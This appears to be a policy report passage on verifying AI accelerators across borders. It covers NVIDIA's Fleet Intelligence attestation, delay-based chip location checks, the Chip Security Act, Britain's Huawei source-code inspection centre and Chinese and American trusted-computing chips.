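Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin accelerators but attests only the last two. The H200, the most advanced chip that Washington has allowed NVIDIA to sell to China, is a Hopper chip. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but that none had shipped by then and NVIDIA has since halted H200 shipments. If the H200s had arrived, Fleet Intelligence could have reported their temperature but not attested their firmware.

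### What a foreign state could learn from the open parts

NVIDIA says it made the agent open source so that customers could audit it. A data centre operator can read the source, save a sample of the output and confirm that the agent collects only machine data. This should reassure operators abroad that the agent isn't copying their models. These checks can't show what NVIDIA does with the data it receives.

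The open agent is less useful to a verifier because it runs on a server that the prover controls. NVIDIA describes signatures on the firmware measurements but not on the utilisation figures, so an operator could presumably edit the agent to report 20% utilisation instead of 90%. Publishing the source makes that edit easier, although a competent state could make it without the source.

The signed measurements are better evidence. A foreign verifier could check the signature and confirm that NVIDIA had certified the signing key. It wouldn't have to accept the cloud service's result, since NVIDIA's attestation software includes a tool that compares the measurements with the expected values locally. The verifier would then know that a chip with an NVIDIA-certified key had reported the firmware NVIDIA expects.

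The verifier still couldn't read the firmware, and it would depend on NVIDIA for the certificates and the expected values. An American verifier might accept this because the US government can investigate NVIDIA and demand documents, but China would be relying on a company under its rival's jurisdiction.

Caliptra could replace part of the closed section. If NVIDIA built it into an accelerator and published the exact version, a foreign expert could read the code that measures the firmware and signs the measurements, instead of taking it on trust. The firmware itself and the manufacturing would still be closed.

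### Using a signed reply to check location

So far, vendors have had more reason to use attestation for locating chips than for counting operations. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) divides location methods into those in which the chip reports its own position, those that infer it from the network's layout, and those that measure delay. NVIDIA's method measures delays to the company's own servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

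A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance d in kilometres must satisfy

d ≤ 300 × t / 2.

A reply that reaches Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the request must have come from within 1,500 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Signals in real networks travel slower than light in a vacuum, which makes the estimate less precise but never makes a distant chip look close.

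CSIS, a Washington think tank, objects in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that smugglers could get around such a check with proxies, virtual private networks or artificial delays. That would be a serious problem for a check that relied on internet addresses. With a signed reply, each of these tricks makes the chip seem farther away, so a smuggled chip would still fail, though a chip in a permitted location might also fail if its network were slow.

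A better attack is to extract the chip's private key, put it on a computer near the landmark server and ship the chip to China. The computer would answer the server promptly with a valid signature. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers broke several confidential-computing products, so attestation from a machine in the prover's own building is only as trustworthy as the physical protection of its keys.

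CSIS raises a stronger objection about chips that don't respond. Some data centres have no outside connection, and large cloud companies rarely run every chip they have bought, so a missing response doesn't prove that a chip was smuggled. An inspector would have to visit, or the owner would have to connect the chip for a scheduled check.

### What vendors stand to gain and lose

The direct cost of a location check is small. CSIS cites an estimate of under $1 million for the firmware update, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers. At the top of those ranges, the first year would cost $13.5 million. NVIDIA made about 180 times as much, $2.4 billion, from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026. The company's reluctance must therefore have come mainly from something other than the direct cost.

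Foreign customers' trust is the most obvious candidate. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. CSIS warns that mandatory tracking could send buyers to suppliers in Europe or Israel, and compares such tracking with the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government access to the keys. The NSA kept Clipper's cipher secret. The device alarmed honest customers even though dishonest ones could evade it. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the government's access by forging a 16-bit checksum.

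CSIS treats this loss of trust as a reason not to put enforcement in chips, but it is also a reason to publish whatever does go in. NVIDIA seems to have reached that conclusion about the agent. When it announced the service, NVIDIA called it optional, promised to make the agent open source, and denied that its chips had tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. A foreign customer can check whether NVIDIA kept its promise about the agent, but has to trust NVIDIA on the denial.

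Publishing the agent's source code lets customers see what it collects, but doesn't prevent NVIDIA from changing its policy on who must use it. On 30 November 2026, less than a year after introducing the service as optional, NVIDIA said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use it so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they have and where those chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 accelerators.

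Trade secrets are a better reason for keeping firmware closed than for keeping the root of trust closed. Accelerator firmware presumably reveals how the chip manages memory, power and errors, which competitors would like to know. The four companies behind Caliptra, two of them rivals in accelerators, were able to separate start-up security from those secrets. Part of a vendor's security firmware may still be mixed in with the rest, and separating it would take engineers who could be working on the next product.

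The schedule matters because designing a leading AI accelerator costs more than $500 million, according to CSIS, and a late release gives competitors time to catch up. Major changes to a chip take two or three years. Public review and committee votes could add to that, since Caliptra took about two years to go from its announcement to version 1.0. A vendor can avoid most of the delay by adopting a finished version, but there is no finished version of an open meter.

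Vendors may also have a legal reason not to collect location data. Under one draft of the Chip Security Act, a company with an export licence would have to report credible information that a chip had been diverted. A vendor that doesn't track its chips has less to report. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That would be harder to say if NVIDIA had data showing that chips were missing. Publishing the tracking mechanism would increase a vendor's legal risk, because outsiders could then show that it had been easy to fool.

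A vendor gains from publishing a design when an important buyer insists on it or when several vendors can share the cost. Both happened with Caliptra. No important buyer has insisted on open accelerator firmware, and a vendor that published it would bear the cost alone, mainly for the benefit of a foreign government that isn't a customer.

### What the industry said in public and in private

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, has opposed the Chip Security Act since shortly after its introduction. In July 2025 it joined other trade groups in a letter asking Congress to fully review feasibility and standards first. In March 2026 it called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

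Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA took a different view in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when he raised the safeguards with the company's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays the interview and adds that Foster admitted they never put anything in writing. NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

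Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection needs support from other sources, and there is a fair amount. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100 chips and cites James Petrie, one of FlexHEG's designers, as saying that the processors already contain the key such a check needs. NVIDIA's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers is stronger evidence than any of these, because the company wouldn't have offered Fleet Intelligence for government audits if it couldn't locate chips at all.

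The association's statement could still have been partly true. A check that works on one H100 may fail across thousands of data centres with different networks, and nobody had tested it at that scale by March. The campaigners reply that the trade groups oppose deploying the technology until someone has validated it worldwide, which requires deploying it. Deploying it in stages would resolve this. The coverage of 100,000 accelerators is arguably the first stage, but it provides little evidence about whether the check would withstand a state trying to defeat it.

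### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. Foster and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, were among the sponsors of a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

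On 4 December 2026 Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard that the last senator whose consent was needed had approved adding the Chip Security Act to the final defence bill. Her sources said the act had changed little. Both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act was likely to become law.

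The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on exported chips. A later draft by Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, allows one year and accepts any of four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic certification by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or by its subsidiary, that all the chips are accounted for
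- a timed signal from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- anything else that the Commerce Department finds can verify location with significant confidence

The draft states that it does not oblige the department to require a kill switch or location hardware, but the department could apparently still choose to require them. Within two years the department would also have to assess stronger mechanisms, including the cost of defeating them and the new vulnerabilities they might introduce. It would then have up to two more years to make any improvements compulsory. The drafting was unfinished, since Congress would receive the report on this assessment a year before the assessment was due.

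Eastland describes the version headed for the defence bill as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that it still allows a choice of methods. The Argentine news site Infobae reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which every advanced processor would have to verify a licence before going online. That would be much closer to Petrie's design, in which chips stop when their licence runs out, and would give foreign buyers more reason to demand to see how the licence check worked.

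### Whether a neutral mandate favours closed designs

The draft does not favor open or proprietary technology, but it would probably help proprietary technology, at least at first. Its deadline is short, and it would require technology that is "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect. NVIDIA already has a product to offer, while an open guarantee processor, which Petrie and Aarne expect to need years of development, could not be ready by then.

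The law would have to satisfy only the US government, which can question NVIDIA's executives under oath and ask to read its source code in confidence. Publishing the code would add some outside scrutiny, but the government would have other ways to learn what the firmware does. A design that gives Washington everything it needs could still be useless for an agreement with Beijing. Once vendors have paid for such a system and trained their customers to use it, they will have less interest in replacing it with one that both governments can check.

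The opposite case rests mostly on competition. A smaller chip vendor has no equivalent of NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence and might have to build one, so it would benefit from a published reference implementation that Commerce had already approved. Caliptra would give it a starting point for identity and signing. It could also adapt NVIDIA's open agent, but it would need its own attestation service behind it.

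Neutrality also has an advantage over requiring open hardware. If Congress demanded a fully published root of trust within a year, vendors would either miss the deadline or publish a rushed design, which could put the same flaw in every company's chips. The draft also allows site audits, which need no new circuitry and suit data centres without an outside connection.

The second stage is a better opportunity. If the law passes in December 2026 with the draft's timetable, the assessment would be due by December 2028 and compulsory improvements by December 2030, which is about when Petrie and Aarne's fastest timetable for integrated hardware would finish. The draft requires Commerce to consult the public and allows it to reward better mechanisms with faster export licences. Commerce could offer that reward to any vendor that publishes its measuring and signing firmware and lets foreign customers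 run the verification themselves. Vendors could keep the rest of the accelerator closed, as they do with Caliptra.

CSIS recommends that the standards agency NIST lead an independent review before any mandate. NIST would be a sensible choice for American companies and most allies, but Beijing would have reason to hesitate because of NIST's part in Dual_EC_DRBG. Beijing would probably want its own engineers to take part in the review or repeat the tests.

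## The UK centre that inspected Huawei's source code

Britain's experience with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, shows what it takes for a state's own engineers to review a foreign vendor's product. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the British government. Its engineers examined the source code of equipment that British phone and broadband operators used or planned to use. The code stayed proprietary, so the engineers could inspect it only with Huawei's agreement.

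### Huawei's money and Britain's security clearances

Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and agreed a budget with it every year, but the British government controlled who could work there. Every employee needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, sponsored their applications. New recruits worked under escort until their clearance came through, typically after six months. In 2017 three of them failed the vetting and had to leave, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*. GCHQ also led the appointment of senior managers.

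The government set up the Oversight Board in 2014 to check that the centre was independent and competent. The head of the NCSC chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from Huawei, the centre itself, government departments, BT and Vodafone. The board reported to the National Security Adviser every year and published its reports. GCHQ could settle disagreements, but the reports from 2018 to 2021 were unanimous, so Huawei's executives agreed to some very critical findings.

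The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence each year, at the government's expense, and the board was satisfied with the results. But the centre still needed Huawei's cooperation. Its director controlled hiring and spending under a letter of authority from Huawei. The letter expired in December 2020, before Huawei had issued a new one. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) adds that a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of products to examine that year.

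Inspectors received source code and hardware, and built copies of the operators' networks to test them. When the centre moved to a new building in 2018, British security teams approved the building and Huawei's headquarters accredited it to hold all the company's source code. In June 2018, the inspectors' government colleagues at the NCSC visited Shanghai and had engineers search Huawei's live development database for a common component, the encryption library OpenSSL. The NCSC chose the component during the visit, which presumably gave Huawei little chance to prepare. The search showed that Huawei's developers could use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, some with known vulnerabilities.

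The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) records that the centre completed 42 product evaluations and four studies of whole networks in 2019. The centre had fewer than 40 staff for most of the year, so evaluating a product took less than one person-year on average.

### How to match source code to a product in use

Reading source code is useful only if the equipment runs software made from it. The equipment itself runs a binary, the machine code that a program called a compiler produces from the source. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same binary. Inspectors can then check a product like this:

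1. The vendor hands over the complete source code and a list of the compilers, libraries and settings it used.
2. The inspectors install those tools on a clean computer.
3. They build the software themselves.
4. They copy the binary from equipment in service, or from the package that operators install.
5. They compare the hashes of the two binaries. If the hashes match, the source code they have read produces the software in use.

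The hashes often differ for harmless reasons. If a program records when it was built, Monday's copy and Tuesday's will have completely different hashes. The compiler may also record the name of a folder or process the files in a different order. The vendor's digital signature causes a mismatch too. Inspectors can't produce it without the private key, so they have to remove it before comparing. Engineers prevent the other differences by using the same date for every build, sorting the files and using exactly the same version of every tool.

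The Banbury centre accepted a looser standard. It called two binaries equivalent if they weren't identical but its inspectors could easily explain the differences.

A match can't rule out a corrupted compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler could add a back door to a program whose source code was clean. If the vendor and the inspectors use the same bad compiler, both binaries will contain the back door and the hashes will match. Rival states would therefore want to repeat the build with a compiler from a different supplier and look for differences in how the two versions behave.

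### Seven years of incomplete code

The centre first tried to match Huawei's code to its products in 2011 and couldn't. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised the complete code, which it delivered during 2017, so the inspectors had worked from partial code for nearly seven years. The board did not accuse Huawei of intending to deceive them.

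Having the complete code was not enough. By July 2018, Huawei and the centre could repeatedly build the released version of only one product, a piece of broadband equipment. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software that their networks didn't have. The HCSEC Oversight Board hoped to cover all the other products by mid-2020, but its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) questioned whether there was any point in continuing until Huawei had rebuilt its process from scratch.

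The inspectors found leftover source code and files from earlier builds on the virtual machines that Huawei used to make its software. Some compilers could produce different output from the same input, and components with the same version number differed significantly. The NCSC concluded that it could have only limited confidence in Huawei's ability to understand what a given build contained. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected the findings at the time.

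Huawei then made some progress. By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds, and Huawei had promised to provide equivalent binaries for all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC still doubted that the progress would last, because Huawei was treating the work as a special project for Britain instead of part of its normal process.

### Whether public source code would have helped

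If Huawei had published its code, programmers elsewhere could have tried to build the products and noticed that files were missing. The inspectors had already noticed this in 2011, so publication would have helped mainly by putting more pressure on Huawei to supply them.

It might also have let countries share the work. In 2019 four British operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei said all the versions came from a global product line but gave no evidence for this, so the centre couldn't rely on analysis done in other countries.

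But publication wouldn't have fixed the build process. Anyone who downloaded Huawei's code and used the same unpredictable compilers would have had the same trouble as the inspectors. Fully open projects can have this problem too. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, an open-source compression tool used in many Linux systems. The attacker had put the instructions that activated it in the package that Linux distributors downloaded but not in the public code repository, so someone who carefully read the repository would have missed them.

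A vendor can also make its builds reproducible without publishing the source. Inspectors could read the code in a guarded room, build it themselves and publish only the hash of the approved binary. Anyone could then compare that hash with the hash of the binary on their own equipment. For the matching problem alone, reproducible builds would have helped Britain more than public code.

### What the inspectors found in the code

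In 2018 the centre evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. Many were serious and quite basic, such as default passwords and weak cryptography. The number of issues rose significantly in 2019, which the NCSC attributed to better inspection and some especially badly written components.

The centre compared two versions of Huawei's 4G base station software to see whether the company was improving. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, in four versions, and 304 partial copies. The newer one had six full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

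The centre also counted how often the software on one of the base station's circuit boards used unsafe memory-handling functions, which Huawei's own coding rules prohibited. These functions don't check whether data fits in the space set aside for it, so an attacker who sends too much may be able to overwrite part of the program.

| Task | Calls to safe functions | Calls to unsafe functions | Unsafe share |
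|---|---|---|---|
| Copying blocks of memory | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | 11% |
| Copying text | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | 22% |
| Formatting text | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | 9% |

Some of the source code was misleading as well. Huawei's developers had included instructions that made the compiler replace a safe function with an unsafe one. An inspector who saw only the safe function's name would have thought the code followed the rules. The board suggested that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". Inspectors therefore have good reason to test the binary even when they have all the source.

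Huawei's repairs could introduce new problems. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment, and operators had to take what the board called extraordinary action to reduce the risk. Huawei fixed the flaws on time, but the repair also added a command that could switch off some of the product's other defences.

### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

The HCSEC Oversight Board still concluded in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) that the centre had provided assurance that the risks were under control, but the board later changed its wording.

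| Report | Main conclusion |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated" |
| 2018 | "Only limited assurance" that all the risks have been sufficiently mitigated |
| 2019 | "Only limited assurance that the long-term security risks can be managed" |
| 2020 | The same as in 2019, after "limited progress" by Huawei |
| 2021 | "No overall improvement" in engineering and security quality during 2020 |

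The board explained the change in 2018 by saying that nobody could trace the software in British networks back to the code the centre had inspected. The change didn't mean that Huawei's products had suddenly got worse. In 2019 the board added that it had seen no credible plan for fixing the underlying engineering. It also stressed that "limited assurance" was not a judgement on how secure British networks were at the time.

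The 2021 report dropped the phrase. The NCSC expected to offer better assurance once a new telecoms security law was in force, so the improvement depended partly on legislation and partly on what inspectors had found in Huawei's code.

### Whether the centre worked

Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, argued that the 2019 report confirmed the company's equipment had no back doors (Huawei, 2019). That claim goes further than the report. The NCSC said only that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The centre couldn't have ruled out back doors in products whose software it couldn't match to the source code.

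Guo's claim that the company's "front doors are always open" was better supported. Huawei paid for the inspectors, let British officials query its development systems and agreed to publish their criticism. Few vendors have accepted so much scrutiny from a foreign government.

The NCSC called the discovery of the defects "an indication of the model working properly". The centre worked as a way of finding problems. Operators learned which equipment was weak and could plan around it. Huawei also fixed specific faults when it had to, and in 2020 it repaired every vulnerability that the centre reported. By the end of that year, Huawei and the operators had dealt with three-quarters of the circuit boards that ran an outdated operating system, counting the 23% that reached the end of their supported life.

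The centre was much less successful at changing how Huawei worked. In 2010 British officials first demanded that Huawei control its software versions properly, and they were still complaining about the problem a decade later. In 2018 Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the NCSC never saw a credible plan for the money. The board had no power over what British operators bought, and Britain was only one of Huawei's many markets.

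### What decided Huawei's exclusion in 2020

In January 2020, after two reports offering only limited assurance, the British government decided to let Huawei keep supplying parts of the 5G network. It classed the company as a high-risk vendor, barred it from the most sensitive parts and capped its share of the rest at 35%. The NCSC gave Huawei's poor engineering as one reason for the high-risk label, but the government thought it could manage the risk, partly by keeping the Banbury centre open.

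The government reversed its decision six months later. In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions, making it much harder for Huawei to obtain chips made with American technology, so Huawei would have to redesign its products around other parts. The NCSC worried that it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance for some of those products. On 14 July the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

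The board said it had no input into either decision. Inspection had revealed the poor engineering years earlier without leading to a ban, and it was the sanctions that changed between January and July. Ministers were also under pressure from Washington and from their own MPs, so the technical argument may not have been the only reason. But the sanctions mattered partly because they affected inspection. In September 2020, after both decisions, the board reported that the centre would probably need much more effort to analyse Huawei's replacement parts, which might limit how many products it could cover.

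The sanctions also delayed some of the centre's purchases of testing tools, because it was part of Huawei's British subsidiary and so was on the US government's list of restricted companies. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC had to move the centre into a new company that wasn't on the list.

### Microsoft and Kaspersky

Microsoft has offered governments access to Windows source code since 2003, and both Russia and China signed up early. It later opened transparency centres, where officials can study the code on Microsoft's premises. These centres provide less scrutiny than the one in Banbury because they rely on visiting experts rather than a permanent staff that tests every version. Access to the code didn't guarantee that a government would accept the software. China barred Windows 8 from new government computers in 2014, more than a decade after it gained access.

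In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian security company Kaspersky. Kaspersky responded with a transparency programme and in 2018 opened its first centre, in Zurich, where visitors could review its source code and updates. It also offered to let an independent party verify its products.

This didn't satisfy the US government. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its software to new American customers and, starting that September, from sending updates to existing ones. The department was concerned that the Russian government could force the company to hand over data or misuse its access to customers' computers. A source code review can't rule out a malicious update later, although joint signing of updates would reduce that risk.

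### An inspection centre for an AI chip vendor

If China set up a similar centre to inspect NVIDIA's security firmware, a team the size of Banbury's could probably manage the work, because NVIDIA sells far fewer kinds of accelerator than Huawei sold kinds of network equipment. The inspectors should insist on reproducible builds before they start reading the code. Designing a small piece of security firmware for reproducible builds from the start is much easier than repairing the build process for a whole product range, as Huawei tried to do.

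British operators owned their Huawei equipment, so they could copy its software and compare it with the inspectors' version. Chinese inspectors couldn't simply copy the firmware from chips in an American data centre, so they would have to compare the hash of the firmware they had built with the hash each chip attested. They would also need to compare sample chips with their layouts, because firmware inspection can't detect a change to the circuits that sign the hash.

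Staffing would be harder to agree on. Britain could vet the people in Banbury because a disloyal inspector would mostly have endangered Britain or Huawei's trade secrets. In an AI agreement, China would want inspectors it trusted, while NVIDIA would worry about what information they might take home. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, so the centre would probably need a licence from the US government. The agreement should protect that licence, and the centre's supply of testing tools, from later sanctions.

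The two sides would also disagree about who should hear about a flaw first. The Banbury centre normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was important enough nationally, the centre could delay giving Huawei the details, as it did in 2019. Britain still wanted Huawei to fix the flaw, because British networks used the equipment. China would have less reason to want a fix for a flaw that let a spy copy an American AI model, so NVIDIA would probably demand simultaneous reporting with no exceptions.

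The agreement should also say what happens if the vendor doesn't fix a problem. Britain could complain to Huawei or stop buying from it, and for ten years it mostly complained. Two states could agree in advance that chips don't count as verified until inspectors have rebuilt the firmware from source code and confirmed that it matches the firmware on the chips. An AI company that wanted to use those chips for declared work would then have its own reason to press the vendor for a build that inspectors can reproduce.

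## Trusted computing chips in the United States and China

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip that stores a computer's keys and records which software the machine started with. It is a simple version of the attestation hardware that an AI agreement would need. Its specification has been public for more than 20 years, so inspectors can read it without the vendor permission they would need to read secret code. The specification comes from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded in 2003. Although anyone could read the specification, China restricted the chip and developed its own version, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM).

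The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) specification describes the commands a TPM must support, but manufacturers keep their circuit designs secret, so a foreign engineer can't tell whether a particular chip meets the specification.

TPMs and TCMs record software in the same way. Before each component starts, the chip updates a stored value:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

H is a hash function, and ‖ means that the chip joins the two numbers end to end. The final value depends on every component and on their order, and a verifier with a list of approved components can recompute it. China's current TCM standard, the National Cryptography Administration's *GM/T 0012-2020* (2020), uses the same rule. The main difference is in the cryptography. A modern TPM typically uses the American hash function SHA-256, while a TCM uses the Chinese SM3.

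### A standard China approved and a chip it kept out

China's restrictions on encryption are older than the Trusted Computing Group. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, dates the first regulations on commercial cryptography to October 1999. They covered the research, production, sale and use of encryption products, according to a leaked cable from U.S. Embassy Beijing (2008). One of the regulator's English names is the Office of State Commercial Cryptography Administration (OSCCA). OSCCA belongs to both the Communist Party's General Office and the State Council, China's cabinet, according to Carnegie Endowment (2019).

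SESEC, the European Union's standards expert in China, traces the TCM to a group that China set up in 2006. The government published the first specification in December 2007. That year, according to the Brussels think tank ECIPE, OSCCA began to treat TPMs as core encryption products, which barred foreign companies from making or selling them in China, even through subsidiaries incorporated there.

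International recognition of the TPM didn't change this. The Trusted Computing Group (2009) announced that version 1.2 had become an international standard, ISO/IEC 11889. A few years later, China, Russia and the United States were among the 23 countries that voted for version 2.0, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015). Microsoft predicted in *Governments recognize the importance of TPM 2.0 through ISO adoption* (2015) that approval would encourage adoption worldwide.

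Chinese law still restricted TPM chips in November 2015, a little over four months after the announcement. *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015), presented that month at the International Cryptographic Module Conference in Washington, lists TPM chips among the products that needed OSCCA's certificate and adds that nobody could lawfully sell or use foreign encryption products in China. Beijing's approval of the specification didn't oblige it to admit chips built to it.

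Computer makers had to adapt their products. According to *Enable TPM/TCM*, a page from a Lenovo server manual, customers in mainland China can't use the server's built-in TPM, but they can plug in a TCM or a TPM from the Chinese company NationZ. The NationZ option suggests that the objection was to foreign chips more than to the TPM specification. For a different server with TPM 2.0, Lenovo also rules out the built-in chip but allows any TPM adapter it has qualified.

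### How TPM 2.0 made room for Chinese algorithms

Version 1.2 of the TPM standard was built around RSA for signatures and SHA-1 for hashing. A chip that replaced them with Chinese algorithms would not have met the standard. In version 2.0, every algorithm has an identifying number, which the chip attaches to its keys and hashes so that software can interpret them. The Trusted Computing Group calls this "cryptographic agility". The manufacturer chooses which algorithms to build in, and the owner usually can't add more later.

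Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023) includes three Chinese algorithms: SM2 for signatures and key exchange, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. China had to publish them before foreigners could include them. Secrecy had hurt WAPI, an earlier Chinese standard for wireless network security. Redmond Channel Partner's *China's Wireless Encryption Standard Rejected* (2006) reports that when members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) rejected WAPI in March 2006, opponents complained that outsiders couldn't take part in its development and that China had released too little information. A Chinese official also blamed diplomatic relations. But the TPM specification was public and foreign-made TPM chips still couldn't get into China, so publication seems to have been necessary but not sufficient for foreign acceptance.

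The two technologies have since become more alike. The commands in China's 2020 standard closely resemble those of TPM 2.0. For example, TPM2_Startup became TCM2_Startup, with the same options for a full restart or a return from sleep. In the *linux* code repository, the developer chench00 describes a TCM built into processors from the Chinese company Hygon. This TCM needed a new driver to send and receive messages, but the driver connects to the part of the Linux kernel that already handles TPMs.

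TPM 2.0 allows a chip to keep separate records with different hash functions, so an AI governance chip could hold a SHA-256 record for American inspectors and an SM3 record for Chinese ones. Each side could then recompute the record with an algorithm it trusted. Both sides would still depend on the same chip, and a sabotaged random-number generator could weaken both the American and Chinese signing keys.

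### What is still unresolved

| Issue | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Chinese algorithms in the international specification | Settled: TPM 2.0 allows them |
| Chinese-made TPMs in China | Allowed, on the evidence of Lenovo's manual |
| Foreign-made TPMs in China | Rules have loosened, but some restrictions seem to persist in practice |
| One standard for both countries | Not achieved: the TPM and TCM remain separate |
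| Acceptance of each other's attestations | Not addressed: a common format doesn't decide whose certificates to trust |

On 26 October 2019, China's legislature passed an Encryption Law that replaced much of the old legal framework. The law divides encryption into core, common and commercial categories, as Steptoe's *The New Chinese Encryption Regime* explains. Core and common encryption protect state secrets. For commercial products, the law promises foreign-invested companies equal treatment and bars officials from demanding source code. It limits compulsory testing mainly to products that affect national security or the public interest, which leaves regulators considerable discretion.

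China's import licensing has also narrowed. According to Inside Privacy's *China Publishes Lists and Rules Related to Import and Export*, the import list covers only four types of hardware, including encrypted phones and fax machines. Security chips are on the export list but not the import list, so China might need a licence from its own government to send guarantee processors to American data centres.

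Pressure to use the TCM has continued for some products. SESEC reports that an early draft of a standard for printers and other office devices made the TCM compulsory. Foreign manufacturers objected to the cost of replacing their TPMs, and the final version, published in September 2024, made the TCM optional. The standard doesn't cover servers, which matter more for AI. In July 2025 China's cybersecurity standards committee announced a revision of its trusted computing standard for servers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Standardisation Administration issued plan for the revision of recommended national standard*.

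Some Chinese companies are also moving to modules that do more than the TPM or TCM. Huawei describes both as passive and promotes a module for its Kunpeng servers that can intervene while the machine starts and runs. A foreign state could find such a module harder to accept than a TPM, because the module can stop software as well as report on it.

### Backdoors, industrial policy or legal control

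Legal control best explains the timing. China regulated encryption products before the TPM existed, so the chip needed approval no matter how open its specification was. But the law doesn't explain why the government kept the rules so strict for foreign companies or paid to develop an alternative.

Industrial policy explains more of that. SESEC says China wanted a technology with "independent intellectual property rights", and a ban that covered foreign-owned companies incorporated in China protected domestic suppliers. In its cable, the US Embassy also interpreted the TCM as part of an effort to promote Chinese standards and reduce reliance on foreign technology. American diplomats were there to represent American exporters, so they had reason to stress protectionism, but the policy fits their description.

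The evidence that fear of backdoors was a motive is mixed. SESEC says security concerns also motivated the TCM, and a state that feared hidden circuits would have reason to prefer a NationZ chip to a foreign one with the same specification. However, according to the 2015 presentation, the certification rule didn't affect software or firmware products, which can hide a backdoor as easily as a chip can.

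Chinese officials were more flexible about foreign algorithms than about foreign chips. In May 2008 the director of the encryption regulator told an American trade official that four categories of security product, including secure routers and databases, could use publicly available foreign algorithms if the products passed testing and a source code review in the regulator's own laboratories. TPMs weren't in those categories, but her answer suggests that the regulator would sometimes accept foreign cryptography if it could inspect the product.

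China probably used the law to keep foreign TPMs out, and it had both security and industrial reasons for doing so. There isn't enough evidence to say which mattered more. A public specification couldn't have satisfied either aim, since it creates no work for Chinese factories and doesn't show what a foreign factory put in the chip. Domestic manufacture helped with both. But if an agreement with the United States relied on Chinese-made chips, the United States would have the same doubt about what was in them, which is why FlexHEG's designers considered having each bloc build its own processor.

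### Germany's objection to the same specification

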